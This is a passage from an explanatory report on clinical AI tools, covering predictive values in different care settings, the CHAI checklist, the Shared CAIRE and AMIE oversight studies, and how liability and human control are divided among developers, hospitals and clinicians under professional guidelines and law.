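| Chance that a negative result is wrong | 20 of 740, or 2.7% | 2 of 884, or 0.2% |

The general formula for the chance that a positive result is right is:

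sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Prevalence* is the share of patients who have the disease, and it sets the odds of disease before the test. A positive result from this tool multiplies those odds by nine (0.9 ÷ 0.1) in either setting. In the specialist clinic, the odds rise from 1:4 to 9:4, so the patient is more likely than not to have the disease. In general practice, they rise from 1:49 to 9:49, so the patient still probably does not have it.

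A dermatologist can reasonably treat this tool's positive result as probable disease, but a GP who does the same will be wrong about five times out of six and will frighten many patients. The GP can still use the result in a smaller role, as a reason to look more closely. For positive results to be as reliable in general practice as in the dermatology clinic, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.2% with no loss of sensitivity. Raising the decision threshold would reduce false alarms, but it usually means missing more disease.

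The negative results look better in general practice, mostly because few patients there had the disease. A vendor might advertise that "99.8% of negative results are correct", but the figure would be 98% even for a tool that cleared everybody.

The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same after the move, but they may not. Specialists see moles that have already worried a GP. GPs see more obviously harmless spots, which are easy to clear, but they may also see smaller and earlier melanomas that the tool could easily miss. The only way to find out is to test the tool on general practice patients.

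The problem grows at home because the tool repeats its assessment. Suppose it checks the 81-year-old woman once a day with the same 90% sensitivity and specificity, and she is really getting worse on four days of the year. In a year, it would produce three or four correct alerts and about 36 false ones. A nurse responsible for 30 such patients would get about three false alerts a day on average. They would probably come in clusters, for example when someone has moved the scales onto a carpet. A nurse who has just followed up three false alerts is likely to respond more slowly to the next alert.

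### How it fails, and who can stop it

Vendors know some of the ways their tools fail, and the Coalition for Health AI asks them to describe the limitations in plain, non-technical language. For the mole tool, a useful description would include the kinds of melanoma it tends to miss and how it handles a blurred photograph. Ideally, the tool gives no result when a photograph is poor. A buyer should be worried if a vendor reports no known limitations, since this usually means that nobody has looked hard enough for them.

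CHAI uses a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum to judge the effect of an error. The grid's levels run from I, the lowest risk, to IV, the highest, and a licensed clinician should decide where the tool falls.

| The patient's condition | The tool treats or diagnoses | The tool drives clinical management | The tool informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not serious | II | I | I |
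| Serious | III | II | I |
| Critical | IV | III | II |

If the clinician rates a possible melanoma as critical, a tool that prints "no referral needed" arguably drives management and falls under level III. The same software would fall under level II if it only showed the GP a probability. The service can lower the risk by giving the tool a smaller role, provided staff don't treat the probability as an instruction.

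The grid doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed cases. A false alarm about a mole leads to an appointment and some worry for the man, while a missed melanoma may kill him. For the woman at home, a false alarm can bring strangers into her bedroom at night. CHAI covers some of this in a separate assessment of eight kinds of impact on patients, including privacy, trust, and "freedom/agency/rights". The team rates each impact's size, how many people it reaches, and whether it is good or bad.

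Stopping the tool can mean that a clinician rejects one result, a patient refuses its use in their own care, or someone switches it off for everyone. CHAI wants written guidance on when users may override the output or bring in other information. It also asks whether patients can opt out, and whether there is a process for informing them and, where applicable, requesting their consent. The developer and buyer should agree early about who is responsible for safety and performance.

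The planning list has several questions about risk management but none about who may shut the tool down. A service should add that question and name the person in its answer. If the home monitoring software sends 40 alerts in an hour on a Sunday, the nurse on duty needs to know whether she can turn it off herself and how staff will check on patients until it works again.

### Does the checklist change decisions?

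Most of the items cover documents and procedures, so a diligent team can complete them without learning much about how staff will behave. For example, a hospital may have excellent written rules on overriding the tool that its nurses have never read. One question in the planning list is whether the tool will lead to better outcomes than current care, which nobody can know before a pilot.

The Coalition for Health AI also says that the checklist is not a pass-or-fail test. That is sensible for a form meant to cover both billing software and surgical robots, but it means a hospital can answer "no" to "Can the patient opt out?" and go ahead anyway. The hospital also can't just add up the "yes" answers, because "yes" is good for most items but bad for others, such as whether the tool might amplify social inequalities. Buyers who want to protect patient agency have to decide for themselves which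 answers would rule a product out.

CHAI's document presents no evidence that organisations choose differently, or better, when they use the checklist. One stated purpose of the 2024 version was to stress-test the checklist in practice and learn which items organisations could manage. Researchers could test whether the checklist improves choices fairly simply, by giving buying teams files on several tools, some with serious hidden flaws, asking half of the teams to use the checklist, and counting how many flawed tools each half accepted. They should also count the good tools each half rejected, because a long form can discourage people from buying anything.

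### Five roles for the same software

A tool that passes the check can be given very different roles. The Shared CAIRE project at the University of York compared five such roles with ordinary care. This table lists them under simplified names, with examples based on the man with the mole.

| Role | What the AI does | What it might do for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows the clinician relevant facts and risk figures | Shows a 3% risk of melanoma |
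| Recommend | Proposes an action, which the clinician accepts or replaces | Prints "no referral needed" |
| Recommend with reasons | Proposes an action and shows the relevant information | Prints "no referral needed" beside the 3% and the features of the mole |
| Talk to the patient first | Questions the patient, then gives the clinician the conversation and a recommendation before she sees the patient | Asks about itching and family history, then reports to the GP |
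| Settle a plan | Agrees a decision with the patient, which the clinician signs off or rejects in favour of a full consultation | Agrees with him on a new photograph in six weeks and sends the plan to the GP |

A tool's role depends on the service as well as the software. In their white paper on the project, Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals about diagnostic tools that become recommending tools when someone links them to a protocol. If a practice's rule is that GPs refer everyone above 5% and nobody else, "3%" means "no referral" whatever the screen shows.

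### What clinicians made of the roles

The project put 21 clinicians, from trainees with two years in their specialty to consultants, through three mock consultations each. Those in diabetes had to decide whether a patient should start insulin, and those in obstetrics whether to advise a caesarean section. The researchers paired the cases with the roles more or less at random, counting ordinary care without AI as the sixth arrangement. They interviewed the clinicians after each consultation and again at the end.

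The simulated AI gave scripted advice, which agreed with clinical guidance in one case from each specialty and contradicted it in another. The third case had no clear right answer, but the AI offered only one option because it oversimplified the patient's situation. This let the researchers watch what happened when a clinician had good reason to disagree with the AI.

Lawton and colleagues report that clinicians generally preferred the tool that informed them without recommending anything, but they give no count. Clinicians liked having exact risk figures, and some showed the figures to the patient. Several found a bare recommendation too simple for a complicated case. One obstetrician objected that the AI had not accounted for a woman's trauma from her last delivery, which mattered a great deal to how she wanted to give birth.

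Doctors in the mock consultations found it harder to disagree with the AI than a survey cited in the white paper suggests. In that survey, by the Alan Turing Institute, 54% of 929 doctors felt confident about ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. In one mock consultation, the AI recommended vaginal delivery for a patient with a vertical scar from a very early birth, even though such a scar is a well-known reason to avoid it. "It made me second guess myself quite a lot," the obstetrician said. A diabetes doctor felt some pressure to start insulin when he would otherwise have continued with lifestyle changes.

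The two conversational roles also had problems. Some clinicians disliked searching through the AI's conversation with the patient for the facts they needed. Another expected more work if a patient arrived believing the decision had already been made, because the doctor would have to change the patient's mind. Having the AI settle a plan that the clinician only needed to sign off was meant to save a consultation, but in these cases every clinician chose to see the patient anyway.

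Thirteen actors completed surveys on 53 of the simulations. The other ten simulations were probably those in which the AI settled the plan, since no actor took part in these. In 41 of the 53, or 77%, the clinician did not tell the actor about the AI. The white paper labels 28 of 35 cases in diabetes and 13 of 18 in obstetrics as disclosure, but these add up to the 41 cases of non-disclosure. The 53 also seem to include consultations without AI, where there was nothing to disclose, so the percentage is approximate. Most actors didn't mind, though a few wondered what else they had not been told. An actor may mind less than a patient who has to live with the decision.

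Outside clinicians then reviewed transcripts. The white paper gives the number of clinicians as 28 on one page and 27 on another. They completed 81 reviews and rated only a small minority of consultations as below expectations, and 73% of the reviewers agreed with the outcome. These verdicts could have been the project's most useful result, but the white paper does not break them down by role, so it is unknown whether clinicians made better decisions with information alone or only felt better about their decisions.

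Every clinician expected to be held liable if a patient came to harm. The actors would mainly have held the clinician responsible, then themselves, and the AI last. Of the outside reviewers' 67 answers, 30 named the clinician alone and four named the hospital trust.

### Seven recommendations and their limits

From these results and their legal analysis, Lawton and colleagues draw seven recommendations:

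1. AI tools should give clinicians information, not recommendations, until the law on product liability has changed.
2. Governments should revise product liability before health services use recommending tools.
3. AI companies should provide training and explain what the tool is for, where they validated it, what data they used and how they set its thresholds.
4. Nobody should treat the AI as a senior colleague to whom a clinician must defer.
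5. Clinicians should use informed discretion in telling patients about AI, with guidance on the critical cases in which they should always do so.
6. Developers should design tools together with the people who will use them.
7. Tools should show enough information to earn trust without overwhelming the clinician.

For patients, the most contentious recommendation is the call for discretion over disclosure. Recommendations three, six and seven would be good advice even if the mock consultations had gone differently. The first two have the largest consequences for buyers. In the meantime, the white paper advises hospitals to think carefully before buying a tool that makes recommendations unless product liability covers harm from bad advice or the vendor agrees by contract to share the loss.

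There is little evidence for the first recommendation. The 63 consultations were spread over six arrangements, so each arrangement was used in only about ten, and each clinician tried just three. The researchers learned what clinicians preferred, but not what happened to patients' blood sugar or babies. The MPS Foundation, which is linked to the doctors' defence body Medical Protection, paid for the work, and its staff commented on the white paper. Medical Protection has an interest in a recommendation that would move some of the liability to manufacturers.

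The script also put the recommending roles at a disadvantage, because the AI's advice was wrong or too narrow in two of the three cases per specialty. This was a fair way to study disagreement, but a tool that was right 19 times out of 20 might have been more popular. Its rare mistakes might also have been more dangerous, because clinicians would have stopped expecting them.

### The case for letting a tool recommend

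Information is useful only to someone who can interpret it and has time to do so. A GP can interpret a 3% risk of melanoma. The paid carer of the 81-year-old woman would probably not know what to do about a 12% risk of decompensated heart failure, and if she were given only that figure, she would still have to decide, despite being the person least prepared to. She could, however, follow the advice "phone the nurse now". Some of the Dutch professionals whom Lukkien and colleagues interviewed wanted this kind of prompt for carers with little medical training.

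Clinicians can need help too. One of the York diabetes doctors valued a recommendation as a quick check when a patient had a problem the doctor had not seen for six months. If a tool chooses better than a doctor in some kind of case, hiding its choice protects the doctor's independence but leaves the patient worse off. Funer and Wiesing's argument that autonomy serves the patient supports the same conclusion.

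The choice of which risk figures to display also influences decisions. A screen that shows the danger of surgery but not the danger of waiting steers the decision towards waiting. The white paper by Lawton and colleagues quotes a doctor who found it unpleasant to disagree with the AI, and places this in a consultation where the AI was only supposed to provide information.

An information-only tool is still the better starting point for a decision that depends on the patient's values and that a clinician can discuss in person, such as whether to remove a worrying mole. A recommending tool makes more sense when the user lacks training, the right response is fairly standard, and a mistaken response is easy to undo. Phoning a nurse meets these conditions, but taking an extra dose of a heart drug does not. This is a judgement based on the arguments, and Shared CAIRE did not test it. It differs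 from the white paper's advice, which makes the change to a recommending tool depend on the law rather than the kind of decision.

### When the AI talks to the patient first

The evidence on the most ambitious roles for AI is the most recent, and much of it comes from Google. Google researchers developed the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a large language model system that questions patients by chat and suggests diagnoses. Most of its tests use a medical school format in which examiners score candidates on consultations with trained actors. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) extended this format by letting actors upload a skin photograph or a heart tracing during the chat, and compared AMIE with primary care doctors.

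In the next version, the AI took the history but a doctor kept control of the advice. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe it in these steps:

1. AMIE questions the patient, forms possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. A second AI component checks each reply and can remove individual medical advice.
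2. AMIE summarises the conversation, and the patient can correct it or add something.
3. The software writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A doctor reads these next to the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

This resembles the York role in which the AI settles a plan, except that in York the AI and the patient had already agreed when the clinician came in. Here the patient hears no diagnosis until a doctor has approved it, so the doctor can change the plan without retracting anything the patient has been told. The drawback is that the patient may first see the plan as a finished message. Unless the doctor chooses a follow-up, nobody has asked the patient whether he would rather have the mole removed.

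The study randomised 60 simulated cases among three arms: AMIE, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and doctors with less than five years of independent practice. All three had to withhold advice and write up the case for a more experienced doctor. Independent physicians rated AMIE's questioning, notes, diagnoses and plans above those of both human groups, and the final decisions after review were also better for AMIE's cases. Doctors took less time to review AMIE's cases than full consultations had taken in earlier research.

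Vedadi and colleagues caution that the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, because they don't normally work under such rules. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the doctors on many measures, possibly because they were more used to this kind of work. The result therefore supports using AMIE to prepare cases for review, but doesn't show that it is better than a doctor practising normally. The review matters because one of AMIE's notes in the study looked complete but failed to mention that the patient might need hospital care.

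*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients, after earlier work with actors. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with an urgent care appointment at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE checked its understanding with them, then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the appointment. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, but the researchers kept it from the patient and doctor and used it only for comparison.

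A physician watched every chat live and could interrupt it for any of four reasons, such as a risk of harm or a patient's distress, but no one had to. The same physician then talked to the patient and corrected any errors. Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in the patient's records. AMIE had listed it in 90% of cases and ranked it in its top three in 75%. Raters who did not know whether AMIE or the clinic's doctors had produced the work found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the treatment plans. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

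These are good results for a first study, which Brodeur and colleagues present as a test of feasibility. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better than they would have without AMIE. None of the 100 chats was interrupted, but the true rate of interruptions could still be as high as about 3%. The doctors could read AMIE's list before making their own, which may have made the two lists more similar and may even have influenced the final diagnosis. Many of the researchers work for Google, which develops AMIE.

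The patients were also a relatively easy group. The clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, and every patient had a single main complaint, spoke English as their primary language and had a computer to chat on. The study excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. When a trainee doctor saw the patient, only the trainee received the transcript, although a senior physician had to oversee the plan. A clinic that copies this arrangement should give the transcript to both doctors.

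Live supervision is the biggest obstacle to drawing conclusions about everyday use. Having one physician supervise each chat is a strong safeguard, but it takes up much of the time the AI might save. If a clinic reviews chats later instead, as in the simulated study, no doctor is there to correct a mistake straight after the chat. Neither study tested that change with real patients.

Google's researchers have since added video and audio to AMIE. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a pilot of 20 simulated cases and a main study of 100, which compared AMIE by text, AMIE by video and primary care doctors by video. The design can help show what the AI gains from seeing and hearing a patient, but actors again played the patients. Simulated testing is typical of the field. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) mapped 557 studies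 of medical AI that carries out tasks in several steps, and found that testing relied mostly on public benchmarks, simulations, old records and small expert panels. Researchers had examined safety and the effect on clinical work less consistently.

### A role for each step

A service can give AI different roles at different stages of a patient's care. Rehman and colleagues divide an emergency visit into phases and assign the AI a job and a human reviewer in each. Before triage, the AI may collect the patient's story, but a licensed nurse decides how urgent the case is. At discharge, it may draft instructions in plain language, but a clinician must approve the text. The paper cites findings that up to 18% of discharge materials written by earlier language models contained potentially harmful errors. Nurses or quality coordinators can review low-risk material so doctors have time for the rest.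 Patients who can't or don't want to use the AI get the same service from staff.

The framework is a proposal that nobody has yet tried as a whole. It requires every automated check-in after discharge to have a named person who will act on the answer within a set time, a rule that would suit home care well. For the woman with heart failure, the service might let the tool ask each morning whether she slept lying flat and advise the nurse to phone if she did not. It would not let the tool tell her to take another water tablet. The nurse on duty would have to respond within two hours. If no one can respond at weekends, the tool should not ask her then, because she may reasonably assume that somebody is reading her answer.

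## Settling who is responsible under professional guidelines and law

A nurse's duty to respond to alerts within two hours is clear, but it does not help the patient if a software fault stops the alert from being sent. In that case, other people may have failed in their duties. A service should decide who is responsible for what before it starts using the tool, because after an accident everyone involved has a reason to remember the arrangement differently.

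### One wrong output and five parties

Suppose the 81-year-old woman's scales lose their connection on a Friday evening. The software fills the gap with the last weight it received, so on Monday it reports "stable, no action needed", although she has gained three kilograms of fluid. A manager at the care organisation turned off the connection warnings months ago because there were so many. The nurse sees a green mark beside the woman's name in a list of 30. The paid carer notices swollen ankles, but her phone shows "no concerns today". The woman mentions she slept in her armchair, which can mean she was too breathless to lie flat, and the carer reassures her that the computer has found nothing wrong.

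The table shows one way to allocate the duties.

| Party | Duty agreed before use | What went wrong | Duty once someone finds the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | State how the software handles missing readings, and test it | The software reused Friday's weight without marking it as old | Correct the fault and warn all other customers |
| Care organisation | Try the tool with the scales unplugged, name someone to deal with lost connections, and give nurses time to review results | Nobody tried it, and a manager turned off the warnings | Check every client with missing readings, report the incident and explain it to the woman |
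| Nurse | Check the date of the last weight before accepting "stable", and act on carers' reports | She accepted the green mark | Examine the woman, arrange treatment and correct the record |
| Paid carer | Report swelling or breathlessness, whatever the phone shows | She believed the message | Tell the nurse what she saw and when |
| Patient | None, but she has a number to call and knows that she may contradict the tool | She mentioned the armchair, and nobody wrote it down | None, but she gets care, an explanation and a route to compensation |

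The patient has no duty to catch the error. She can help if she wants to, but a service has no safeguard if it relies on a woman with early dementia to notice a software fault.

Whether the nurse is at fault depends on what the developer and the organisation gave her. If the screen shows the date of the last weight and she has time to read it, accepting a three-day-old reading is her mistake. If it shows only a green mark, she had no way of noticing that the reading was old. A service can check in advance whether each person has the information, time and authority to carry out their duties, and any duty they could not carry out belongs to someone else.

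Software can help keep track of who has to act. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (Medda and Gong, 2026) describes a system in which each task has an owner and a deadline. Sending a message doesn't complete a task, which stays open until someone confirms the outcome or accepts responsibility for it. If contact fails, a fallback person takes over. The AI may propose a step, but it cannot alter the care plan, the patient's consent or the list of contacts. Medda and Gong tested the design on 18 scripted situations, such as a withdrawn consent or a service that fails to respond. It followed the rules in all 18, while one simpler design did so in two and another in one. They derived the situations from the same requirements as the design, and no patients took part, so the result shows only that the software does what its designers intended.

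It also helps if investigators can trace where an error began. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency medicine tool that records the probability of every option at each step. The researchers ran it on the records of 546 past admissions. In the four cases where it was confident but wrong, they could trace each decision to a single imaging report. A log like this would quickly expose the reused weight. It would not show that the nurse had 30 clients and a short morning, so the organisation has to record working conditions as well.

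In the United States, most of these duties fall on the organisation. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued joint recommendations, summarised in the JAMA article *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026). They advised hospitals to test tools on local data, audit them regularly for bias, train staff for their particular roles and report safety events confidentially to independent bodies. The Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* (2026), considers the recommendations a good start but worries about small hospitals that can't afford the checks. He also points out that no federal regulator reviews the vast majority of medical AI. In many cases, therefore, only the hospital checks a developer's tool before clinicians use it.

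### What professional guidelines ask of the individual

Professional guidelines mostly address the clinician. Examples include the World Medical Association's International Code of Medical Ethics, last revised in 2022, and the American Medical Association's policy on "augmented intelligence". The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US licensing boards, published recommendations on AI in 2024, and the American Nurses Association adopted a position statement on AI in 2022. UK doctors follow the General Medical Council's *Good medical practice* (2024), and UK nurses follow the Nursing and Midwifery Council's Code. The Australian regulator Ahpra and its National Boards issued AI guidance in 2024.

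| Body | What it asks | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| World Medical Association | Doctors take responsibility for their own medical decisions and don't change a sound judgement on non-medical instructions | Not by itself |
| American Medical Association | Liability should fall on whoever can best foresee and prevent the harm. Anyone who mandates a tool, and so prevents others from reducing its risks, should carry the liability | No, it is a lobbying position |
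| Federation of State Medical Boards | Doctors can give reasons for following or rejecting the AI's advice, and answer for resulting harm | No, but state boards can discipline doctors under their own laws |
| General Medical Council | Doctors work within their competence and answer for decisions they make with AI | Yes, and a serious breach can cost a doctor their registration |
| Ahpra and National Boards | Practitioners apply their own judgement to every AI output, even if the product has regulatory approval | The guidance explains existing codes of conduct, which the boards enforce |
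| Nursing and Midwifery Council | Nurses answer for their own practice and for what they delegate | Yes, for everyone on its register |
| American Nurses Association | Nurses remain accountable for their practice even when technology fails | No, since state boards license nurses |

Nearly all of these texts give the clinician the final responsibility, and the binding ones can be enforced only against clinicians. Only the American Medical Association's policy considers who required the tool. Under that policy, a hospital that forces a GP to use the mole tool and leaves her no way to reduce the risk would be responsible for the harm. But the association represents doctors and is arguing to reduce their liability, and no court has to follow its policy.

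The guidelines also don't cover everyone who provides care at home. England has no professional register for paid carers, so the woman's carer is bound by her employer's rules and the general law. The woman's daughter isn't bound by any professional code. The nurse is accountable for what she delegates to the carer, so she should check that the carer knows which symptoms to report and understands that they still need reporting when the result is "no concerns today".

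### What the law says about clinical control

The EU's AI Act gives the fullest list of duties. Omeljančiuk and colleagues explain how it divides them for high-risk systems. The *provider*, usually the developer, must make the system accurate and robust, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The *deployer*, usually the hospital, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 14, that person must be able to do five things:

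1. understand what the system can and cannot do
2. remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
3. interpret its output correctly
4. disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
5. intervene in its operation or stop it

The Act doesn't regulate the clinician directly. It treats her as the person the hospital assigns to oversee the AI, and she depends on a system that others designed and installed. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also object that the Act treats oversight mainly as a feature of the product. Even if a developer supplies an excellent override button, the hospital can make it hard to use, for example because every override means more tests and paperwork.

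These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date generally applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Until then, a European hospital that wants trained overseers with real authority has to provide them under its own policy or existing national law.

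The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision support software from the US definition of a medical device only if the software gives its advice to health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for it, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the advice. The home monitoring tool would probably not qualify, because it analyses sensor signals and sends messages to a carer and a daughter. The review condition is useful for patients, but software can meet it even if none of its users has time to do the review.

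A separate US rule, issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, deals with discrimination. It gave care providers that receive federal funding until May 2025 to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision support tools use inputs such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. This gives the organisation a duty that no individual clinician could fulfil, since a GP can't tell from single patients that a tool misses more melanomas in one group.

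In the UK, much of the law is still to come. On 10 September 2026, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published an independent advisory commission's 44 recommendations as *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*. According to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*, recommendation 28 calls for contracts that clearly divide responsibilities between manufacturers and care providers, and recommendation 33 makes providers responsible for training their staff. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the commission wants patients to have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. The commission hopes that better contracts will prevent frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight" of what happens after a tool goes into use.

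The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The response makes no immediate legal changes, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), so a nurse who accepts a false "stable" assessment from an AI tool this winter will face the same law as before. Stronger accountability is one of ten priorities for the coming year.

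### The liability sink

According to the argument that clinicians become liability sinks, they are held liable for an AI tool's errors because patients can claim against them more easily than against the developer. If the tool misses the man's melanoma, he knows his GP's name and can obtain her notes. He may have to show what was wrong with software he can't inspect to win a case against the developer, which can reply that its instructions told the GP to use her own judgement. So he claims against the GP, even if the tool failed because it was trained on too few suitable photographs. The developer then has less reason to collect better ones, because its mistakes cost it little.

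Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe the moral side of the problem as a *responsibility gap*, in which a clinician has to answer for a result without matching insight into the system that shaped it or control over it. To the objection that doctors have always relied on laboratories, colleagues and protocols, they reply that the people behind these can, in principle, explain their contributions and let others question them, while nobody may be able to reconstruct how an opaque AI reached its output.

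This answer works for the mole tool but not for the reused weight. An engineer could probably have found that fault in an afternoon by unplugging the scales. It went unnoticed because nobody was assigned to look for it. Some of what people call an AI responsibility gap is poor organisation, and assigning duties clearly can close that part without any advance in explaining AI.

The word "sink" can also mislead people about who pays. Employers are usually liable for their staff's negligence, and in England a state scheme has covered claims against GPs for NHS work since April 2019. The GP would therefore be unlikely to pay the man's compensation herself, and the health service would be paying for a developer's mistake. She could still face a complaint, an investigation by her regulator and months of worry.

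There is still a good case for keeping one clinician clearly answerable. The patients in the DESIREE groups wanted someone they could reach. If the developer, the hospital and the software supplier share responsibility, each can refer a harmed patient to the others. People may also check less carefully when they expect someone else to check again.

### What patients expect from the clinician

The clearest figures come from prostate cancer. In early 2024, Browning, Ghosh and colleagues surveyed members of 12 UK support groups about AI that helps a pathologist examine biopsies, and received 130 responses (*Exploring patient and clinician opinions, perspectives and acceptance*, 2025).

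| Statement | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| Comfortable with AI assistance, but wants a pathologist responsible for interpreting the output and for the final report | 122 of 130 |
| Comfortable with an AI result of "no cancer", but wants a pathologist to double-check it | 120 of 129 |
| The pathologist should decide whether AI assistance is appropriate | 103 of 128 |
| Comfortable with AI replacing a second pathologist's opinion | 61 of 129 |
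| Wants to decide personally whether AI is used | 34 of 129 |
| Comfortable with an unchecked "no cancer" result if the pathologist has confidence in the AI | 30 of 130 |

Acceptance fell from 94% to 23% when the pathologist didn't check the individual result. These patients wanted the pathologist to look at their biopsy, not just to have general confidence in the software. Most were happy to let the pathologist choose the tool, which makes sense if they expected the pathologist to check its results.

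The figure of 122 needs careful interpretation because the statement combined being comfortable with AI and wanting a pathologist in charge, so a patient who felt strongly about only one of these might still have agreed. All the respondents were men over 45 who belonged to a support group, and at least 1,092 members had received the invitation. Browning and colleagues also asked clinicians who treat prostate cancer. All nine who replied accepted AI assistance if a pathologist was in charge, but 20 others didn't reply.

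Patients in the United States had similar expectations some years earlier. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, held 15 focus groups with 87 people between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants expected their clinicians to protect them from the AI's mistakes and to have the final say over treatment. "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool," one of them said. Some would give the software more authority, as long as a clinician provided checks and balances. They also worried that doctors who got used to AI would lose the skill to work without it, which would gradually erode this protection. No participant knew of AI having affected their own care, and almost half had worked in health care or health science.

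Both studies support having a clinician who actually checks the result. They give much less support to holding clinicians liable for faults they could not have found, because wanting a pathologist to be responsible for a report is different from wanting the pathologist to be liable for a programming error.

### Three ways to move the cost

*Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody can prove carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence and, in technically complex cases, can presume a defect that the patient would find too difficult to prove. This removes much of the man's disadvantage against the developer. In Britain it is less clear whether software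 counts as a product, and the Law Commission of England and Wales began a review of product liability in 2025. The Shared CAIRE researchers wanted product liability reformed before health services use tools that make recommendations.

Even a good product liability law would not cover every wrong output. Software that silently reuses an old weight looks defective, but a mole tool that misses one melanoma in ten may not be if its documentation gives that same rate. The man whose melanoma it misses might then have no claim against the developer. The law also would not cover the manager's decision to turn off the warnings. The woman would need to bring a negligence claim against the care organisation for that.

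An *indemnity clause* is a promise in a contract that one party will repay the other's losses. A hospital can use one without waiting for Parliament. However, if the developer limits its promise to one year's fee of £20,000 and a claim comes to £2 million, it pays only 1%. The developer may also exclude any use outside its instructions, or go bankrupt. A large hospital group can negotiate better terms, but a practice with three doctors will probably have to accept the terms it is offered. Some clauses make the buyer cover the developer's losses instead. An indemnity clause settles who pays in the end, but it does little to help the patient win a claim because he isn't a party to the contract.

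The UK commission recommends *shared responsibility*. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* reports that between 77% and 88% of each group of respondents considered the legal framework for liability insufficient or full of significant gaps. The charity Patient Safety Learning reports a strong consensus that accountability should not rest with one person or institution, although health professionals also wanted to maintain clinical accountability. Minutes of the National AI Commission's second meeting describe unclear liability as a significant blocker to adoption, so clearer rules would benefit more than just patients. This evidence reflects the views of commissioners and people who chose to respond, and can't show that sharing responsibility makes care safer.

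Sharing responsibility works only if each party has a specific task, as in the table for the woman's scales. A rule that "everyone is responsible for safe use" would have changed nothing that Monday. *Liability in AI-driven healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion from ethics councils in Portugal, Spain and Italy, compares the three countries' liability models and discusses a more cautious route, a "liability sandbox", which is a supervised trial on a limited scale. It could be a good way to find out whether new liability rules lead developers to fix faults sooner or merely to charge more.

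The remedies complement each other fairly well. Product liability is suited to faults in the software, and a contract can divide duties between the developer and the buyer. The organisation should bear losses caused by how it set up and staffed the service. The clinician is then left responsible for her own mistakes, including failing to look at information she had in front of her and had time to read.

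### When the final decision is only a signature

Having a human make the final decision does not protect patients enough if that person lacks time to check the AI's work, though many services would say it does. Suppose a pathologist has three hours to sign off 60 prostate biopsies that an AI has already assessed. If a proper check takes eight minutes, she can check 22 of them and has to sign off the other 38 without a proper check. Almost all the men in the prostate survey wanted a pathologist to interpret the AI's output, but most of the men in this example would not get that.

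Gaps in training can also go unnoticed. A pathologist may have plenty of time but check the wrong things because she does not know that the software does badly on slides from her laboratory's new scanner. A warning on page 60 of the manual does not help her unless her training covers it.

Authority is the hardest of the three to see from outside. Some participants in Richardson and colleagues' groups feared that insurers would pay only for treatments that the AI recommends. A doctor could still overrule the software, but her patient would have to pay for the treatment. A hospital also limits doctors' authority, on a smaller scale, when it lets them depart from the AI's output but counts each departure against them.

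Omeljančiuk and colleagues therefore argue for *meaningful human control*, which means that the institution must provide the conditions in which a clinician can judge whether an output suits the patient, instead of only giving her the right to reject it. They set out five requirements, each of which protects a different part of her role. The last column gives examples of questions a service could use to check them.

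| Requirement | What it protects | A question for the service |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy of clinical judgement | The decision | When did someone last override the tool, and what happened to them? |
| No forced automation | Room to deliberate | Can a clinician leave the tool unused for one patient without a penalty? |
| Traceability and explainability | Access to the evidence | Can she see which data led to the output, and how old they are? |
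| Transparency towards patients | The patient's part in the decision | Does the patient know enough to object? |
| Retaining clinical authority | The choice of tools | Can clinicians have a bad tool withdrawn? |

This goes further than the AI Act, because a service can fail all five questions even when the product passes all of the Act's design tests. The argument is an ethical one, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues did not test whether services that meet the requirements make fewer mistakes.

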